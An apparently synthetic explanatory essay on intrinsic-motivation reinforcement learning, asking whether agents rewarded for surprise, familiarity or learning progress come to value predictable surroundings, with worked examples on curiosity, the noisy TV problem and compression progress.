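# Do learning agents come to value the conditions that make their own prediction possible?

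## What it would mean for an agent to value predictability

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and learns from the results. Most agents learn from a reward, a number that a programmer has tied to some task, such as the score in a game. Researchers have also built agents whose reward comes from their own predictions. Some earn reward when an observation surprises them, some when their predictions improve, some when nothing surprises them, and some for having control over what they will observe next. All of them need some regularity in their surroundings, because no agent can learn to predict pure chaos. The question is whether such an agent comes to favour regular surroundings, and whether it could end up wanting regularity for its own sake, as some people like a tidy desk even when they have no work to do.

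In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Tetris without giving it the score. In Tetris, blocks fall into a shaft, completed rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The agent earned more reward the more the board resembled boards it had already seen in that game. A growing, messy pile keeps producing new boards, while clearing rows brings back the old, nearly empty ones. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not die, matching an agent whose reward directly penalized dying. Two comparison agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse.

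Whether the familiarity-trained agent values an orderly board depends on what "values" and "orderly" mean.

### The parts of a learning agent

At each step, the agent's policy, a learned rule, turns an observation into an action. The environment responds with a new observation, and the agent gets a reward. The reward is extrinsic if it comes from a task set from outside and intrinsic if the training program computes it from the agent's own predictions, learning or control. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

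Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from a given state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, builds it from the return, the sum of present and later rewards:

G(t) = r(t) + γ · G(t+1)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 received fifteen steps from now counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as an immediate measure of performance and value as performance in the long run.

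A state can have high value even when its immediate reward is low. Berseth and colleagues also built a maze in which enemies chase the agent and one room is safe. The doors on the way there change position from game to game, so looking for them brings unfamiliar sights and little immediate reward. An agent trained for familiarity, with an extra bonus for exploring, learned to accept that early surprise for much less of it later. The doorways had high value in the technical sense, but that does not mean the agent cared about them.

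The part of an agent that predicts the next observation is its world model. It gives each possible observation a probability p, and the surprise of what then happens is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Take a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A model that knows this has a surprise of 0.15 bits at heads and 3.32 bits at tails, and its average is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

This average, taken under the true probabilities, is the coin's entropy, and no model can achieve a lower average surprise over a long run of tosses. A model that assigns heads and tails equal probability has a surprise of exactly 1 bit on every toss.

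Surprise therefore depends on the model as much as on the world, so the everyday sense of the word is misleading. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the example of a creature in a dark room. The room hardly changes, yet most creatures would find it very surprising to be there, because it violates the expectations they already have about light, food and so on.

### Ignorance and chance

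About 0.53 of the mistaken model's 1 bit is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the coin's bias and would disappear with more tosses. The other 0.47 bits are aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the coin itself and remains however many tosses the model sees. The difference matters a good deal for an agent rewarded for surprise, because the agent can keep earning reward from aleatoric surprise indefinitely.

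*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns against treating the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as absolute, since a change of model or context can turn one into the other. For example, a camera that tracked a coin's spin might make some of the apparent chance in the toss predictable.

Young (2026) gives another argument against the usual definition in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose a learner can look in two places, and a hidden fair bit, 0 or 1, decides what appears at the second. The first place shows only coin flips unrelated to the bit. A learner that takes all its data from the first place stays exactly 1 bit uncertain about the second, however many observations it makes, while a single look at the second place removes all of that uncertainty. The uncertainty is ignorance by any sensible standard, but more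 data from the first place doesn't reduce it.

Young's example is about training data for prediction systems, but it applies more strongly to an agent that moves around, because such an agent chooses its own data. If it stays in a region it predicts well, its errors can be close to zero even though it knows nothing about the rest of its world. Low surprise is therefore poor evidence that an agent understands its world, unless we also know how much of that world it visits.

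### Two ways to predict better

An agent can reduce large prediction errors by improving its model, or by changing what it has to predict, either by moving somewhere simpler or by rearranging its surroundings. The Tetris agent kept its surprise low largely by managing the board.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two routes learning and steering. They study forecasts that influence the thing forecast, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently for that reason, and so gets the click. They split the error that a new model makes once it is in use:

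error in use = error on current data + (error on the data the model brings about − error on current data)

The first term measures learning and the bracket measures steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the equation a tautology, but it is useful because the two terms can change in opposite directions. Suppose that 90 percent of visitors currently click on a clip and a new model forecasts 99 percent. For current visitors, this forecast has an average surprise of 0.68 bits, compared with 0.47 for an accurate one. If the site then acts on the forecast by moving the clip to the top of the page, so that 99 percent do click, the average surprise falls to 0.08 bits. Steering contributes −0.60 bits, and the overconfident model ends up with lower average surprise than an accurate model that leaves the click rate at 90 percent.

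A falling error curve looks the same in both cases. Testing the model on data from before it had any influence can tell them apart, because it isolates the first term. Influence can also make prediction harder. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that forecasts an empty road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

### Three claims in the word "value"

In the weakest sense, an agent values predictability if its training reward is higher in predictable states. One can check this by reading the reward function or computing the reward along recorded runs. The Tetris agent values predictability in this sense because its reward is the logarithm of the probability that its model assigned to the board.

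Watching the agent play is a much worse check, since opposite rewards can produce the same behaviour. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games with surprise as the only reward. They removed the signal that a game had ended, so that death was just another change in the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, running out of lives restores the full wall. The agent had seen that wall many times and could predict it well, so dying earned little reward. Someone who recorded only survival would wrongly attribute the same motive to this agent, whose reward favours the new, and to the agent that stays alive in Tetris because its reward favours the familiar.

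A stronger claim is that the trained policy reliably seeks predictable states, which does not follow from the reward. In the maze with the safe room, the agent rewarded only for familiarity never explored well enough to reach the room, although being there would have earned it high reward. Evidence for this claim has to come from the agent's choices. One test would be to switch learning off, put the agent in unfamiliar layouts, offer it a predictable region and an unpredictable one that are otherwise alike, swap their positions, and record how long it spends in each.

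*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a measurement of this type, though for attraction to noise. The maze contained a room with a "noisy TV", a source of random signals that the agent could not influence. An agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of its time in that room as a comparison agent trained to reach a goal state. It kept doing so after finding the goal, which suggests that it was not just passing through on its search.

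The strongest claim is that predictability is a terminal goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake, rather than an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it leads to something else. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* illustrates the difference with a child who does homework out of fear of punishment, hope for a dream job years later, or enjoyment of the maths. Only in the last case does the child do the homework for its own sake, although the hope for a job is as internal as the enjoyment. "Intrinsic" therefore does not mean "internal", though the two are easy to confuse when discussing machines. A reward that a program computes from an agent's own predictions is intrinsic in the engineers' sense, but this only describes where the training signal comes from and leaves open what the agent pursues.

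In another of their examples, a child who loves tennis but has no particular liking for bicycles rides one to the court. If the court moved next door, the child would presumably stop cycling. A similar test for an agent would be to cut the link between predictability and whatever it used to bring, then see whether the agent stops seeking predictability. One could also test whether the agent gives up other rewards to get predictable surroundings, and whether it defends those surroundings against disturbance in situations unlike its training.

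Even a positive result would leave room for doubt. A policy with learning switched off may carry on from habit. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019), a review of animal and machine research, describes how a bell that has often preceded food becomes a secondary reward that motivates a dog. A quiet room could come to motivate an agent in the same way, so a good test would have to run with learning on, and for long enough that a mere association could wear off.

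Sources also disagree about how far the reward determines what an agent values. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* states that a reward signal defines the agent's goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* denies this for deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, and argues that reward strengthens certain computations inside the agent without becoming its goal. If this is right, the Tetris agent may have acquired something like a goal of keeping piles low, and low piles happen to go with familiar boards in Tetris.

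### Four kinds of predictability

"Predictable", like "value", can mean several things. In its simplest sense, it describes observations that do not change, such as the sight of a white wall. Oudeyer and Kaplan define a familiarity reward that grows as prediction error shrinks. They note that it differs only slightly in mathematical form from a reward for novelty, and that it typically will not push an agent to explore.

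Observations can also change according to a rule that a model can learn. A light that alternates between red and green is predictable in this way, but not every world model can capture the pattern. The density model of Berseth and colleagues rates a state by how well it fits the states seen so far, regardless of which one came just before, so the light produces 1 bit of surprise at every step indefinitely. The network used by Burda and colleagues predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, so it can reduce its error on the light to zero. "Low surprise" therefore means different things for these two agents.

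An agent could also value surroundings in which it knows what its own actions will do. Empowerment rewards this by measuring the most information that the agent's possible actions can carry to its later observations. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) interprets empowerment as a combination of control over outcomes and variety among them. It is therefore low when the agent faces a white wall, which offers no variety, or a storm, which it can't control. Kiefer notes that the demand for variety seems at first sight to conflict with minimizing surprise.

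Finally, a place may hold structure that the agent has not learned yet, so its errors are large now but will fall with practice. A reward for learning progress is meant to draw the agent to such places, but Oudeyer and Kaplan show how easily it can fail. If a robot tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to stare at a white wall, its error drops sharply. A program that only compares recent error with earlier error will reward the robot for progress, though the robot has learned nothing and has only moved to an easier target. To avoid this, the program has to compare errors within one kind of situation.

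These kinds of predictability also differ in how long they can motivate an agent. Baldassarre observes that hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, while the motivation to acquire a piece of knowledge tends to go away for good once the agent has it. Empowerment measures a property of the environment or of the agent's actions, so it need not fade this way.

### The four rooms

Four imaginary rooms make it possible to compare rewards on equal terms, by asking what each would pay an agent for staying.

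The dark room always shows the same thing. It comes from an old objection to theories on which brains minimize surprise, which is that if they were true, animals would find a dark, unchanging chamber and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection at length. The dice room shows the result of one roll of a fair six-sided die at each step. The pattern room shows one binary digit at a time from a fixed string of 100, about half of them ones, and starts again when the string ends. The agent does not know the string at first. The agent's actions have no effect in these three rooms. The workshop has four buttons, and each button always produces its own distinct picture.

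In this example, the die is truly random, so no camera or better model would help the agent predict it. The agent can remember the whole string in the pattern room. Its world model starts blank, without the built-in expectations that would make darkness surprising to an animal.

| Room | Unchanging observations | Learnable dynamics | Known effects of actions | Structure left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
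| Dark room | Yes | Yes, almost at once | None | None after the first few looks |
| Dice room | No | Only the odds | None | None once the agent knows the odds |
| Pattern room | No | Yes | None | The string, then nothing |
| Workshop | Only if the agent keeps to one button | Yes | Yes, after trying each button | Four pairings of button and picture, then nothing |

The first time the pattern room runs through its string, the agent can predict it no better than a series of coin flips. The pattern shows only when the string repeats, so an agent that leaves before then never finds out that there was anything to learn. In the workshop, the agent can make the room resemble the others. Pressing one button forever produces an unchanging picture, pressing at random produces noise, and working through a fixed sequence of presses produces a pattern.

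## Reward for prediction error and the noisy TV problem

The oldest of these rewards gives an agent more the worse its world model predicts. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, as Bhaskara and Wang (2026) recount in *Curiosity-Critic*. A model usually does badly on things it has seldom met, so large errors ought to lead the agent to the parts of the world where it has most to learn. Researchers call this a curiosity reward, and in its basic form it is the surprise of the next observation:

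r(t) = −log₂ p(x(t+1) | x(t), a(t))

Here x(t) is the current observation, a(t) is the action, and p is the probability the world model assigned to the next observation. In practice, Burda and colleagues use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, a larger distance always means greater surprise.

When an agent in the workshop presses the second button for the first time, the world model receives the action and gives each of the four pictures a probability of 1/4. The picture that appears therefore has a surprise of −log₂ ¼, or 2 bits, which becomes the reward. The training program then adjusts the world model to give this picture a higher probability after the second button, and adjusts the policy to press that button more often. The first adjustment reduces the reward that the second trains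 the agent to seek. To keep getting rewards, the agent has to move on to new errors, unless it finds one that learning can't reduce.

### What the four rooms are worth

Assume that the world model knows which observations each room can produce and starts by treating them as equally likely. The rewards, in bits, are then as follows.

| Room | First step | After learning | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
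| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dice room | 2.585 | 2.585 | 2,585 |
| Pattern room | 1 | 0 | About 100 |
| Workshop | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Every roll of the die has a surprise of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, on the first step and on the millionth. The pattern room yields 1 bit per digit until the string repeats and the model can recall it. The workshop yields 2 bits for the first press of each button. The world model takes the button press as an input, so an agent that keeps pressing buttons at random earns nothing more, even though a person watching the screen would see noise.

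With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the dice room forever is worth 2.585 / (1 − 0.99), or about 259 bits, compared with 63 for the pattern room and less than 8 for the workshop. A better world model would not change this because, as Burda and colleagues point out, even an agent with a perfect model will look for the transitions with the highest entropy. The agent would leave the dice room for a room with a twenty-sided die, which gives 4.32 bits a roll.

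The noisy TV problem is named after its standard example, a television showing white noise. The pattern room and the workshop attract the agent only while it predicts them badly. Only noise keeps attracting it, which is the opposite of a preference for predictability.

### Changing what the agent has to predict

Two well-known variants keep the prediction error but compute it on something other than the raw observation.

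Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, start from an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, so its error stays high, although the leaves make no difference to it. Their remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or ICM, trains a network to look at two successive observations and work out which action the agent took between them. To do this, the network compresses each observation x into a list of features, φ(x). A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

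r(t) = (η/2) · ‖ predicted φ(x(t+1)) − φ(x(t+1)) ‖²

The constant η scales the reward. Leaves give no information about the agent's action, so the features don't need to include them, and their movement should add nothing to the reward.

In the dice room, ICM features can leave out the die, as intended, because the roll carries no information about what the agent did. They can leave out the digits in the pattern room for the same reason, and then the agent gets no reward for a regularity it could have learned. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that affect the agent but are outside its control, such as a car driven by someone else. The training task gives only a weak incentive to include them, and Burda and colleagues list the possible loss of such information as a drawback.

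The other variant drops the prediction of the future altogether. In random network distillation, or RND, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, one neural network has random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the observations the agent has met and tries to reproduce those numbers, and the reward is its squared error:

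r = ‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

Here f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one that learns. Their outputs have no meaning in themselves, but the error between them tends to be small for observations like those already seen and large for unfamiliar ones.

The RND paper lists four reasons a prediction can be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or training has failed to find the best available model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. RND removes randomness from the target, because the fixed network always produces the same output for the same observation. It also avoids the capacity problem if the learning network is at least as capable as the fixed one.

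Under RND, all four rooms eventually stop giving reward. The die has only six faces, and once the learning network can match the fixed network's output for all six, their order doesn't matter. For the same reason, the reward in the pattern room runs out after the agent has seen a 0 and a 1 a few times, long before the string repeats. RND rewards unfamiliar observations, and a die has too few faces to keep supplying them. White noise on a television almost never produces the same frame twice, so whether the reward fades there depends on how well the learning network generalizes from old frames to new ones.

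### Curiosity without a task

Before RND, researchers had mostly used curiosity to supplement a task reward. Burda and colleagues removed the task reward from 54 environments: the 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two physics simulations, a version of Pong with a learning agent on each side, and two three-dimensional mazes. They used the game score only to measure what the agents had learned.

Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment. Curious agents outscored a random agent in 75 percent of the Atari games when they used ICM-type features, and in 70 percent when they used features from a fixed random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. In Pong, the two sides learned to keep the ball in play long enough to reach a limit of the emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to their actions.

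Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because designers arrange them so that players see new things as they progress. Curiosity is a poor guide when novelty and progress aren't linked, and in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey a curious agent could score lower than one that acted at random.

Dying returned the agents to the game's familiar opening, and their avoidance of it should be interpreted with similar care. The experimenters hid the end-of-game signal because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for an agent to get a high score. Pathak and colleagues offer a related explanation for why their own Mario agent learned to kill and dodge enemies although it got no reward for either. An agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, so it soon runs out of prediction errors to be rewarded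 for.

On this account, the agent avoids dying because death returns it to the familiar opening of the game, where there is little prediction error to reward. If the game restarted each time in a level the agent had never seen, dying would be rewarding. The RND experiments show that safety itself matters little to these agents. Once they had collected the points they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of underground rooms full of traps, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

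Pathak and colleagues' tests on later Mario levels show what happens when prediction errors run out. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third with no further training. After more training there, with curiosity as its only reward, the average was 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent reached a point it could not get past, had already learned to predict everything before it, and so received almost no reward. Its policy slowly degraded, which they liken to boredom. With so little reward, the agent had no reason to stay in the predictable part of the level, and training did not maintain the skills it already had.

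### Noise in the surroundings and noise on a remote control

None of the 2018 games produced a clear case of an agent fixating on noise, so Burda and colleagues built a maze to test for it, with nine rooms and a reward of 1 at the far end. An agent with no curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both ICM and random features, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

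ICM had passed what looks like the same test a year earlier. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise in a maze from the game Doom. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

The difference is whether the agent controls the noise. In the Doom maze, the noise was there whatever the agent did, so the features could omit it. When the agent has a remote control for a television, a sudden change on the screen is good evidence that it has just pressed the button. Features that help identify the action therefore have to register the screen, and they probably carry some of its random content too. Adding a fifth button that rolls a die to the workshop would create the same problem. The Doom test was also easier because its noise filled the same part of the view in every room.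 The noise could drown out useful errors, but no place in the maze was noisier than another, so there was nowhere for the agent to get stuck.

Agents can find ways to produce unpredictable observations that nobody intended. In the RND experiments, the Atari games used "sticky actions", so the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Near the boundary, sticky actions make it impossible to know whether the next step will take the agent across, and the two rooms look quite different, so the prediction error there stays high permanently. This agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus and 8,152 for one with the RND bonus, which shows that a bonus for prediction error can be worse than no bonus when the environment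 is partly random.

RND has a weakness of its own, which shows in the noisy-room test from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, where the RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long with the noise as the goal-seeking agent. The RND agent also had a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as its novelty bonus. The maze was a continuous space of 11 by 11 units with four rooms. The noise was an extra number in the agent's observations, which was redrawn between 0 and 11 at every step in one of the rooms. The experimenters measured exploration by dividing the space into 371 cells, counting different values of the noise as different places. After 300,000 steps, the RND agent had visited 91 percent of the cells and the goal-seeking agent 36 percent.

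This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the RND agent probably found most of its cells in the noisy room, where standing still brings new ones. The maze has 121 floor cells. If 25 of them are in the noisy room and each is counted once for each of eleven noise levels, the total is 371, of which only 96 are outside the room. The RND agent must then have collected at least about 240 of its cells in the noisy room.

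The noise slightly reduced both agents' success rates. The RND agent's rate fell by about 11 percent, from 90 percent without the noise, and the goal-seeking agent's fell by about 8 percent, from 98 percent. A companion experiment suggests that randomness isn't the whole explanation. It replaced the noise with a third direction that the agent could move in freely but that had no bearing on the goal. The RND agent covered 65 percent of the enlarged space, and the goal-seeking agent covered 40 percent. RND draws an agent to whatever looks new, including noise, which keeps producing new observations.

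A more recent method does better. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, train one network to represent the present observation and action and another to represent later observations, so that moments from the same stretch of experience end up close together. The reward is the distance between the present and what actually follows. If the networks were perfect, its average would be

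r = −Σ p(future | now) · log₂ [ p(future | now) / p(future) ]

which is minus the number of bits that the present gives about the future. Fresh noise adds nothing to this sum. The current roll of a die says nothing about the next one, so the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero.

Mohamed and colleagues tested their agent on a 256-by-256 grid with a region of random colours, and it still covered every square. This is good evidence that the noise didn't trap the agent, but weaker evidence that the noise didn't attract it, because coverage doesn't measure how long the agent stayed in each square and the test included no RND or ICM agent for comparison.

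The method also does not reward predictability. When scored within each room and only on the next observation, the ideal form of the reward is 0 in both the dice room and the dark room. It is −2 bits in a workshop where the agent uses all four buttons equally often, because each press determines which of four pictures will appear. The agent would get the lowest reward in the only room where its actions have effects it can foresee.

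### Is the noisy TV only an estimation fault?

One might object that this behavior comes from a measurement error. The designers wanted to reward what the agent could still learn, but they used total prediction error because it is easy to compute. On this view, noise attracts the agent only because total error includes aleatoric uncertainty, and an agent with a better estimate of what it could still learn would ignore the television.

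Bhaskara and Wang put the objection in its most exact form. They begin with a broader aim, lowering the world model's error on everything the agent has ever observed. Added up over a whole training run, each visit then contributes the error at the time minus the error that will remain when training ends:

r = current error − error that will remain

The second term is the noise floor. Raw prediction error, including the ICM version, is the special case where the floor is zero, which would be correct in a world without randomness. The floor isn't known in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang train another network, the critic, to estimate it from the errors that remain just after each update of the world model. The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, so it can converge well before the world model does. In a grid world with both learnable and random cells, the world model learned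 faster and became more accurate with this reward than with raw prediction error, RND or a bonus for rarely visited states.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) had earlier subtracted the noise differently in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. Their network predicts the next observation and the variance around that prediction, and the reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance. For a die, the best prediction is 3.5 and the variance is 2.92. A roll of 6 gives a reward of 6.25 − 2.92 = 3.33, a roll of 3 gives 0.25 − 2.92 = −2.67, and the average over all six faces is zero.

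They first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. When the reward was plain squared error, it stayed much higher for the random pairs than for the fixed ones, but when the variance was subtracted, the reward became the same for both. In mazes with a television that the agent could switch on, only the agent rewarded with the variance subtracted explored to any significant extent. Without the television, both kinds of agent explored about equally well.

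The objection is largely right. Subtraction removes the attraction of the dice room, even when the agent controls the noise. But if an agent is rewarded only for surprise, it is odd to call its attraction to the room an estimation error. The agent earns the most reward there, and a perfect world model would predict that. The designers chose the wrong reward, and training reinforces the behavior that earns it, even if they intended something else.

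The noise floor is also harder to estimate than in the die example. On the first pass through the string in the pattern room, a network that predicts 0.5 for each digit always has a squared error of 0.25, and it will soon learn to predict a variance of 0.25 as well. The reward then drops to zero, so the agent may leave before the string repeats, whereas plain surprise would have kept rewarding it with 1 bit per digit. No estimator can avoid this, because nothing distinguishes the string from coin flips until it repeats.

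Limited models cause a similar problem. Bhaskara and Wang note that their floor includes any error the agent's particular model cannot reduce, and they regard this as an efficient use of limited capacity. The floor therefore also treats a pattern too long for the agent's memory as noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, a 2025 paper whose method rewards learning progress instead, still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

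If the estimate were perfect, though, the dice room would give a reward of 2.585 − 2.585 = 0 bits per step from the beginning. The pattern room and the workshop would give rewards until the agent had learned them, and the dark room would still give none. The agent would no longer have a lasting incentive to seek noise, but it would not gain one to seek order. Once it knew all four rooms, it would have no more reason to stay in the workshop than in the dice room, and it would leave either one for any place it could not yet predict but could learn to.

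## Reward for learning progress and compression

Rewarding improvement is almost as old an idea as rewarding error. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, dates his first curiosity reward to 1990 and recalls that by the next year he wanted to reward the predictor's improvements instead, because noise keeps producing errors but no improvement. Researchers call this reward learning progress:

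learning progress = error before the update − error after the update

The program has to measure both errors on the same observations, or it will reward the robot for turning from the leaf to the white wall.

### Bits saved on the agent's own history

Compression progress is Schmidhuber's more ambitious version. The agent stores everything it has ever observed, and a program called the compressor keeps looking for a shorter description of that history. Whenever it finds one, the agent gets the number of bits saved as its reward:

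r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(t+1))

Here h(t+1) is the history including the newest observation, p(t) is the old compressor, p(t+1) is the improved one, and C is the length of the description in bits.

Compressing sounds like a different job from predicting, but a good predictor can do both. Suppose a model watches a screen and gives picture A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. It can then use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a string of them in only one way. The history A B A A C A B D becomes

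0 10 0 0 110 0 10 111

which is 14 bits, compared with 16 if every picture took two bits. Each codeword is exactly as long as its picture is surprising, with 1 bit for A and 3 bits for D. The length of the code is therefore the total surprise, and a model that makes the history less surprising makes it shorter by the same number of bits. For probabilities that aren't neat powers of 1/2, other codes come within a bit or two of the same total.

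Decoding the history requires the model, so the compressed length has to include the model's size. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, give this as the main difference between compression progress and learning progress, which ignores model size. Under learning progress, an agent in the dice room with a large memory could store every roll in its world model, look the rolls up again, and record 2.585 bits of progress per roll forever. Counting the model's size removes this gain, because storing a roll adds as many bits to the model as it saves in encoding the history.

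### What the four rooms give

We assume that the program first updates the world model after 200 steps, and that until then the model assigns equal probability to every possible observation in a room. We also assume that a simple rule, such as "repeat the last 100 digits", takes 10 bits to write down. The agent's actions take the same number of bits in both descriptions, so they don't affect the comparison. In the workshop, the agent has tried all four buttons.

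| Room | Old description (bits) | New description (bits) | Reward | Reward after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dice room | 517 | 517 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern room | 200 | 110 | 90 | 0 |
| Workshop | 400 | 18 | 382 | 0 |

The model already treats the die as fair, so its predictions can't improve. A loaded die would give a small reward while the agent learned the odds. In the pattern room, the new description contains the 100-bit string once and the rule for repeating it. In the workshop, it contains a table with two bits for each button and a rule for using the table. Schmidhuber makes the same comparison between an agent sitting in the dark and one facing a screen of white noise, and calls both kinds of data boring.

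The exact rewards depend on when the update comes. If the compressor noticed the repetition only at step 1,000, the pattern room would give 1,000 − 110 = 890 bits instead of 90. Adding up the rewards over a whole run shows why, because the intermediate descriptions cancel:

total reward = total surprise of the observations as they arrived − length of the final description

This has the same form as Bhaskara and Wang's difference between the current error and the error that will remain, but it also includes the size of the model. It rewards an agent most for data that look random for a long time and then turn out to be simple.

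An agent rewarded for compression progress gets no reward for data that are already simple. Schmidhuber calls an observation beautiful, for a particular observer, if the observer needs few bits to encode it, and interesting while that number is still falling. A listener choosing a song should avoid both one they have just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and harmony are so strange that they can't find any pattern in it. A workshop the agent has mastered is as beautiful to it as it will ever be, but no longer interesting. An agent with this reward will look for order it doesn't yet know and leave once it has learned it.

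To choose well, the agent also has to guess where it will make progress before it tries. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as expected future compression progress, and ask how well past progress predicts it. They search for better descriptions of a piece of data by allowing increasingly complex models. If the last improvement came at a complexity of m bits and the search has since reached t bits, the chance of any further improvement is roughly proportional to 2^−(t−m), so it halves with each extra bit that brings no improvement. The size of the earlier improvements hardly matters. Their proof assumes that the data come from a very general random source, such as randomly typed programs. Simulations with three simple kinds of computer showed the same trend.

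An agent that used this rule would quickly give up on anything that had stopped producing learning progress. That is sensible on average, but the agent would also give up on data containing a deep regularity that takes a long search to find. The theory allows for such data, though they are rare.

### Learning progress in experiments

The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* is Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, which uses two networks. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The error model g trains on a queue of recent errors and estimates how large an error the previous version of f would have made in the same situation. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new one, both as logarithms:

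r = g(x(t), a(t)) − log MSE( x(t+1), f(x(t), a(t)) )

MSE is the mean squared error of the prediction. The method uses an average instead of comparing the new dynamics model directly with a saved copy of the old one. That comparison would be simpler, but the paper proves that comparing with a single earlier model can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something.

Because of the logarithm, halving an error gives the same reward whether the error was large or already tiny, so an agent can keep getting rewards in a perfectly regular place until its network stops improving there.

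The paper also relates the reward to information gain, a measure of how far the data move the model's beliefs about its own parameters. Under its theorem, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and one is zero exactly when the other is. Because the bound is one-sided, a large reward does not guarantee a large information gain, although the paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of it. The theorem also assumes that the data affect the model's beliefs only through its mean squared error, that the updated model is close to the best fit, and that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. The last assumption fails in a regular building with one noisy television, which is the kind of world LPM is designed for, so the case for LPM depends on the experiments.

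In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' digit test, LPM's reward fell to zero for both the fixed and the random pairs after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the variance-subtracting method. A harder test put agents in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, which they saw only through images. One version of the maze had no noise, one had a wall of static, and one had an action that replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM agents visited an average of 1,348 places across the three versions, 7.6 percent more than the next best method. They came second in the version without noise, visiting about 1,269 places, compared with 1,276 for a method that rewards distance from places already visited.

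The experimenters also used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added a control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers, then measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
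| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| ICM features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduces LPM's performance far less than any rival's, but without noise LPM came fifth of the seven methods in the full comparison. With noise, it leads disagreement by six percentage points, but its results varied by about 15 points between the five runs, so a larger experiment could easily reverse the order.

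In a run on Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's reward shrank as the agent had less left to learn, then jumped at about 20 million steps, when the agent reached a part of the game it had not seen before.

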